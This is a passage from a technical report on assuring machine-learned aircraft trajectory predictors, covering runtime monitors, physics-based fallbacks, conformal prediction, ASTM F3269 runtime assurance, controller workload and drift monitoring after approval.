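Two developers could both claim to have verified robustness with results that are not comparable. One might show that moving an aircraft's position by 50 metres never moves the forecast by more than a mile. The other might allow a change of 450 metres and report that a computer search found no shift larger than a mile, which is not a proof. EASA would have to judge each case without a published limit. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as technology-independent,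 which makes them widely applicable but unlikely to settle such details for trajectory predictors.

Standards may eventually fill some of the gap. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so it does not help fill it. ED-324 could make developers' evidence more consistent, but no process standard can make a proof practical for a model as large as FlowATC if the tools to verify it do not exist.

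Conventional assurance has a related weakness, since meeting all 71 objectives at level A does not establish a particular failure rate. But it has decades of service experience behind it, while learning assurance has almost none. Flow planning and arrival sequencing would be sensible places to gain that experience first. In conflict detection, the present framework could support a learned predictor that adds alerts but cannot suppress those of the existing tool. A conflict would then go undetected only if both tools missed it, although too many extra false alerts could still lead controllers to ignore a real one.

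## Monitoring and fallback during operation

Even a predictor that has passed its tests and gained approval will eventually meet a flight unlike any in its test data. A safer design does not rely on the learned predictor alone. It has five parts:

1. Input checks look for late, missing or implausible data.
2. The learned predictor makes a forecast.
3. A physics-based fallback makes its own forecast.
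4. Output checks look for paths that the aircraft could not fly.
5. A decision rule accepts the learned forecast, widens its margin of uncertainty, or rejects it and uses the fallback.

Engineers call the checking components runtime monitors.

### One update cycle

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 480 knots and broadcasts its position every five seconds. The software checks the age of the latest report, compares the broadcast speed with the speed calculated from successive positions, and compares the broadcast position with the radar position. If the two positions differ by more than 450 metres, the software uses the radar position and marks the track as doubtful. Both predictors then forecast the next 10 minutes.

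The output checks apply limits on speed, turn and climb. Two forecast points 30 seconds apart should be about 4 nautical miles apart. If they are 6 miles apart, the aircraft would have to fly at 720 knots, so the forecast fails. For turns, the limit follows from the bank angle φ and the airspeed V:

turn rate = g · tan φ / V

An aircraft flying at 480 knots with a bank of 30 degrees turns at 1.3 degrees per second. At the same speed, a predicted turn of 90 degrees in 30 seconds would need a bank of 53 degrees, which no airliner uses in normal flight. The limit on predicted climb rate has to depend on aircraft type and altitude, because many airliners can climb at 3,000 feet per minute at low level but not near their maximum altitude.

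These limits stop broken forecasts but not plausible wrong ones, such as an averaged path between two common routes.

Engineers can also build physical limits into the predictor. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026) use a model that learns thrust and airspeed from data and feeds them into BADA, whose energy equations constrain the predicted path. But a fallback that also uses BADA would be less independent of such a predictor.

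The decision rule then compares the two forecasts. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Difference at 10 minutes | Action |
|---|---|
| Under 3 miles | Accept the learned forecast with its normal margin |
| 3 to 8 miles | Widen the margin to include both paths |
| Over 8 miles, or a failed output check | Reject the learned forecast and use the fallback |

Engineers should set the threshold for disagreement between the learned predictor and the fallback from recorded differences between the two. For example, the learned forecast might have a typical error of 2 miles and the fallback 3. If the errors were independent, the typical difference would be √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both predictors lack the same information, the typical difference is only 1.8 miles. A threshold calculated as if the errors were independent would then be about twice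 as wide as it should be.

Physics-based and learned predictors can both estimate the uncertainty of the paths they predict. Graas (2021), in *Uncertainty Modelling in Aircraft Trajectory Predictions*, produced a spread of possible descents to Schiphol with each type of method, using a particle filter as the physics-based one. A decision rule could then account for the uncertainty in each forecast by checking whether the two spreads overlap.

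Suppose the flight plan has a 30-degree turn in five minutes, but the learned predictor forecasts straight flight. The two paths are about 21 miles apart at 10 minutes, so the rule selects the fallback. This is correct if the aircraft follows its plan, but the learned forecast is better if the controller has cleared the aircraft to skip the turn and nobody has updated the plan. A more cautious rule would send both paths to the conflict detection tool and give an alert if either leads to a conflict, but it would also produce more false alerts.

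### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether a track resembles the training data. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the input, μ is the average of the training inputs, and Σ describes how much the input variables vary and how they vary together. With a single variable, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. With several, D is also larger when the combination of values is unusual. For example, a true airspeed of 250 knots and an altitude of 35,000 feet are each ordinary for an airliner, but the combination is not.

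The detector can miss an anomaly or raise a false alarm on a familiar flight. As with conflict alerts, changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A hypothetical control centre that handles 100 aircraft and checks each one every five seconds makes 72,000 checks an hour.

| Alarm threshold | Anomalous tracks missed, per check | Normal tracks flagged, per check | False alarms per hour |
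|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1% | 720 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.1% | 72 |
| High | 40% | 0.01% | 7 |

Even the medium threshold, with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, produces more than one false alarm a minute. If there are two real anomalies a day, each lasting five minutes, they span 120 checks in total, and the detector flags 108 of those checks. It also raises 1,728 false alarms that day, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms are real.

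Waiting for two alarms in a row helps less than it seems to, because a flight that looks unusual once will probably look unusual five seconds later. If 30 per cent of false alarms are followed by another on the same aircraft, about 22 pairs remain each hour, compared with about one every 14 hours if false alarms were independent.

For most of these alarms, it is better for the software to widen the forecast's margin than to alert controllers, because a false alarm then only makes the forecast less precise for a few seconds.

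Some monitors test predictions using the predictor's own uncertainty estimates. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for safety-critical engineering, cites evidence that these estimates get worse under distribution shift, when an independent check matters most. The monitor also needs notices of airspace closures and runway changes, because the track alone does not reveal them in time.

### Conformal prediction

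Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a region around each new forecast. Let α be the share of these regions that users will allow to miss the aircraft's actual trajectory.

1. Collect n recorded flights that played no part in training, called calibration flights.
2. Make one 10-minute forecast for each flight and measure its distance from the aircraft's true position.
3. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
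4. Draw a circle of radius q around each new forecast.

With 19 calibration flights and an accepted miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 4.2 miles, every new forecast gets a circle with a radius of 4.2 miles.

The circle contains the aircraft's true position with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new flight and the calibration flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the flights is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the k smallest with a probability of at least k/(n + 1), here 18/20. As *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains, the method assumes nothing about the predictor or the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor predictor, but the circle is large.

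### The cost of very high coverage

For the circle to be finite, k must not exceed the number of calibration flights:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1

Conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration flights for 90 per cent coverage and at least 99,999 for 99.999 per cent (α = 0.00001). With fewer, no calibration error is large enough to serve as the threshold q, so the prediction region is infinite, as *SPARC* (2024) notes for a controller that uses conformal prediction.

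With exactly 99,999 flights, q is the largest error among them. One diversion to another airport could make q 50 miles, and a circle that size is useless for conflict detection. A centre with 3,000 flights a day would collect enough in 34 days, but those flights are unlikely to be exchangeable with flights in another season.

The guarantee above also covers only one moment in the forecast. To cover a path of 20 points, engineers can divide the accepted miss rate by 20 and draw a region for each point, but this makes the regions larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compares this with a method that calibrates the whole path at once. In simulated flights of an F-16 fighter, the separate regions covered 99.3 per cent of paths on average, while the joint method covered 95.3 per cent with smaller regions.

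The guarantee is also an average over all flights. If 90 per cent of flights are level and the circles contain 94 per cent of them, coverage in descent could be as low as 54 per cent while overall coverage would still be 90 per cent. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) found a much smaller variation in ambulance travel times, with coverage ranging from about 86 to 92 per cent across dispatch priorities. Engineers can calibrate each flight phase separately, but they then need enough flights for each phase.

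### Distribution shift and attack

Flights in a thunderstorm are not exchangeable with calibration flights in clear weather. Suppose sideways errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 miles, so calibration gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.9 miles either way. If a storm doubles the standard deviation, the same interval covers only 67 per cent of flights, and the display does not show that coverage has fallen.

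An attack breaks the guarantee more directly. An attacker chooses an input because it causes a large error, so that input is not a random draw from ordinary traffic. False positions in the calibration data can also make q too small or too large.

Robust versions widen the region in advance. If a shift changes the probability of any event by at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε, so engineers can calibrate for 95 per cent coverage to keep at least 90 per cent when ε is 5 percentage points. *When Environments Shift* (2026) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) use more refined limits of this kind for trajectory predictors. Engineers must choose ε without knowing how large a shift the next storm or attack will cause. For 99.999 per cent coverage, adding ε to the target in this way is useful only if ε is below one in 100,000.

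Adaptive conformal inference changes the size of the region as errors come in. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the update rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest region missed and 0 if it did not, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and λ at 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises it by 0.5 points, so nine successes offset one miss. Adding up T updates gives

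average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (λT), with t = T

Because αₜ stays between about −0.05 and 1.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 forecasts is within 1.9 percentage points of the target, regardless of traffic conditions. But *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) points out that this guarantee holds only over long intervals. With a target of 10 per cent, the 100 misses allowed in 1,000 forecasts could all occur during one storm.

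The method also can't measure a forecast's error until the forecast time arrives. With a forecast every five seconds, the software makes another 120 before it can score a 10-minute forecast. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends the long-run result to delayed outcomes, with looser limits. *SCORE* (2026), which concerns drones in enclosed spaces, notes that a drone on a single pass never receives the errors. A control centre is better placed because it can learn from all its traffic. However, if spoofing gives an aircraft a false position, the software measures the forecast's error from that position, so a bad forecast can score as a success.

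### Aviation trials

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* (Simons, 2026), the largest aviation trial here, used about two years of operational data to add uncertainty intervals to an existing arrivals forecast at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic provider. The intervals scored 25.1 per cent better than a statistical error margin on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The adaptive version kept closer to its 90 per cent coverage target than a fixed calibration. For forecasts 150 minutes ahead, some decision thresholds reduced both missed capacity breaches and false warnings compared with the existing forecast. This is good evidence for flow planning, but a count of arriving aircraft is easier to forecast than the path of each one.

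In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that warns a test pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds 0.5 g. They calibrated it on ten sets of 50 unsafe simulated manoeuvres and tested it on 500 others. On average, the share of unsafe manoeuvres without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 calibration runs, however, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2 per cent, with a finite threshold. A simpler monitor that applied the known acceleration limit to the predicted state distinguished safe from unsafe manoeuvres better than their general method.

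In a smaller trial, *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) set a tolerated error rate of 5 per cent, but for one participant the predicted range missed the actual workload at several points. One person's ratings cannot establish a miss rate, but a calibration based on some controllers may not suit another.

### Runtime assurance

A wide prediction region indicates that a forecast is uncertain but does not provide a better one. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) therefore combines conformal prediction with a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar situations. The general method, runtime assurance, lets a complex component operate only while a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. *GURU* traces this method to the Simplex architecture of 2001.

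The main aviation standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which the standards body ASTM revised in 2021. The left column below lists the components it defines, and the right column applies them to a trajectory predictor.

| ASTM component | Trajectory prediction |
|---|---|
| Complex function, which has not gone through the accepted assurance process | Learned predictor |
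| Input manager | Input checks |
| Safety monitor | Output checks, comparison with the fallback, and the decision rule |
| Switch | Software that passes the chosen forecast to the conflict detection tool |
| Recovery function | Physics-based predictor |

Everything except the complex function needs enough evidence of safety for its role. The monitor must act before the system reaches an unacceptable state, so the standard separates the trigger threshold from the final limit. If a drone descends at 3,000 feet per minute and needs 10 seconds to level off, a monitor protecting a minimum height of 1,000 feet has to act at 1,500 feet or higher, assuming the worst case in which the descent slows only at the very end. For a conflict detection tool, the equivalent margin is the time that the fallback and the controller need before the aircraft come too close.

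The protection also covers only situations that both the monitor and the recovery function can handle. If the monitor detects a storm but the recovery function cannot forecast diversions around it, the protection does not cover that storm. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit ground systems.

Flight experience supports using this approach to control aircraft. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one of the standard's worked examples, predicts an escape path and takes control just before it would be too late to fly it. The US Air Force has used the system since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows how NASA extended this work from fighters to small drones and light aircraft.

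Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones for use over cities. The safety functions ran independently of the autopilot, which was not fully assured, and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a mathematical safety filter to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which monitors kept an aircraft taxiing system that used a neural network safe despite defects in the network.

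This evidence applies only partly to trajectory prediction. A taxiing aircraft can stop and an F-16 can pull up, but no forecast is safe regardless of what the traffic does. The physics-based fallback can also be wrong by several miles.

### When switching is unsafe

Switching to the fallback helps only if it is better than the learned predictor across the cases that trigger the switch. In the earlier example, about 6 of every 100 alarms were genuine. Suppose the learned predictor is badly wrong in all 6 of those cases and in 1 of the 94 false alarms, while the fallback is right in all 6 but badly wrong in 9 of the false alarms. Switching at every alarm would then increase the number of bad forecasts from 7 to 9.

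Switching between predictors can also confuse the controller. If the difference between forecasts hovers around the 8-mile threshold, the displayed path could jump by 8 miles every few seconds, and a predicted conflict could appear and disappear. Engineers can prevent this by returning to the learned predictor only after the difference has stayed below, say, 6 miles for a minute. ASTM's architecture allows a return once the complex function, here the learned predictor, behaves acceptably again. The display should also show the controller that the source has changed, especially if they have just turned an aircraft because of the learned forecast.

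Regional interference could make the software switch to the fallback for every aircraft at once, so the fallback must have enough computing capacity for the whole centre. A test with one aircraft would not reveal a shortage.

If both predictors use the same false position, comparing their forecasts does not reveal the error. A position 5 miles too far east moves both forecasts about 5 miles east, and the difference between them stays the same. Switching predictors would replace one wrong forecast with another. This is a common-cause failure, and detecting it requires independent information such as radar.

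Where there is no radar, the system should mark the forecasts as unreliable and stop presenting the absence of alerts as a sign of safety. Controllers can then increase horizontal separation, or they can rely on vertical separation because GNSS spoofing usually leaves the altitude correct.

### The controller as part of the design

Under the standard, a person may also take the role of the recovery function, as ASTM notes. This is reasonable only if the controller has enough time. Suppose two aircraft are flying directly towards each other at 480 knots each. If one turns immediately, it needs the following change of heading for them to pass 5 miles apart:

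| Time before they would meet | Change of heading |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 4.5 degrees |
| 2 minutes | 18 degrees |
| 1 minute | 36 degrees |

Suppose a controller takes three minutes to notice that the tool has failed, one minute to find the conflict and one minute to give an instruction. That uses half of a 10-minute warning. Noticing may take longer if the failure is a missing alert. The display should therefore show when the monitor has rejected a forecast or lost a data source.

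Experiments show that a useful tool can make people less likely to notice its mistakes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated traffic. A reliable conflict detection aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when the aid was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

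Workload seems to be part of the reason. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. The participants were much worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When supervision was their only task, they detected failures efficiently in both cases. The participants were not controllers, but a busy controller also has other tasks besides checking a predictor.

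A prediction tool can also increase the traffic allowed into a sector. Suppose a team of controllers can handle 40 aircraft an hour with the tool and 32 without it. If the tool fails at a busy time, planners can stop more aircraft from entering, but the team still has to handle those already there. An organisation that relies on controllers as the fallback should either keep traffic near the lower figure or test how the team copes with a sudden failure at the higher one.

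Controllers need to practise without the tool to keep the skills they would use if it failed. The closest evidence comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) observed 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Finding conflicts is also mostly a mental task, so controllers may lose more skill than their fluent handling of routine traffic suggests. Simulator sessions should include unannounced failures as well as announced ones, because only unannounced failures test whether controllers notice that the tool has failed.

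### Drift, incident reports and retraining

Traffic changes gradually as airlines buy new aircraft and authorities redesign routes. EASA's proposals call for monitoring after approval, and trajectory prediction suits it well because the true position becomes known within minutes. Engineers can track a running total of excess error:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 2.1)

Here eₜ is the day's average error in miles. The total stays near zero while the average is at its normal level of 2.0. If a route change raises the average to 2.3, the total grows by 0.2 a day and passes an alarm threshold of 0.5 on the third day.

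An overall average can hide a serious local problem. If errors on 2 per cent of flights triple from 2 miles to 6, the overall average rises only from 2 miles to 2.08, which is too little to trigger the alarm. Keeping separate totals for each route, flight phase and aircraft type would expose more of these problems, although each additional total can cause more false alarms.

Controllers' actions complicate the comparison, as they do in tests on recorded traffic. When a controller turns an aircraft to prevent a correctly forecast conflict, the forecast looks wrong. The records should therefore include controllers' instructions so that analysts can separate these cases from real errors.

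Incident reports can reveal problems that no automatic measure covers. Each report should include the input data, both forecasts, the monitor's results and the model version, because engineers need them to tell whether a sensor fault, an attack or an ordinary bad forecast caused the problem. People cannot report conflicts they never noticed, so the software should also search each day's records for aircraft that came close to the separation minimum without an alert.

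Retraining can correct drift but introduce new faults. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 test conflicts and the new one misses 80. If the old model detected 50 of those 80, retraining has fixed 70 failures and created 50. Controllers who know the old model's weak points would have no warning of the new ones. The recent records used for retraining may also contain spoofed positions, or too few emergencies for the model to retain what it learned about them.

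A new model also invalidates the old calibration, because q came from the old model's errors. Engineers have to recalibrate the regions and recheck the thresholds for comparing the two predictors. They can then run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing its forecasts to controllers, examine every case where the two models' forecasts differ substantially, and keep the old version ready to restore. ASTM intends its architecture to allow upgrades of the complex function with little change to the original approval. For a learned predictor, keeping most of that approval is justified only if the monitor and fallback still work with the new model's errors.
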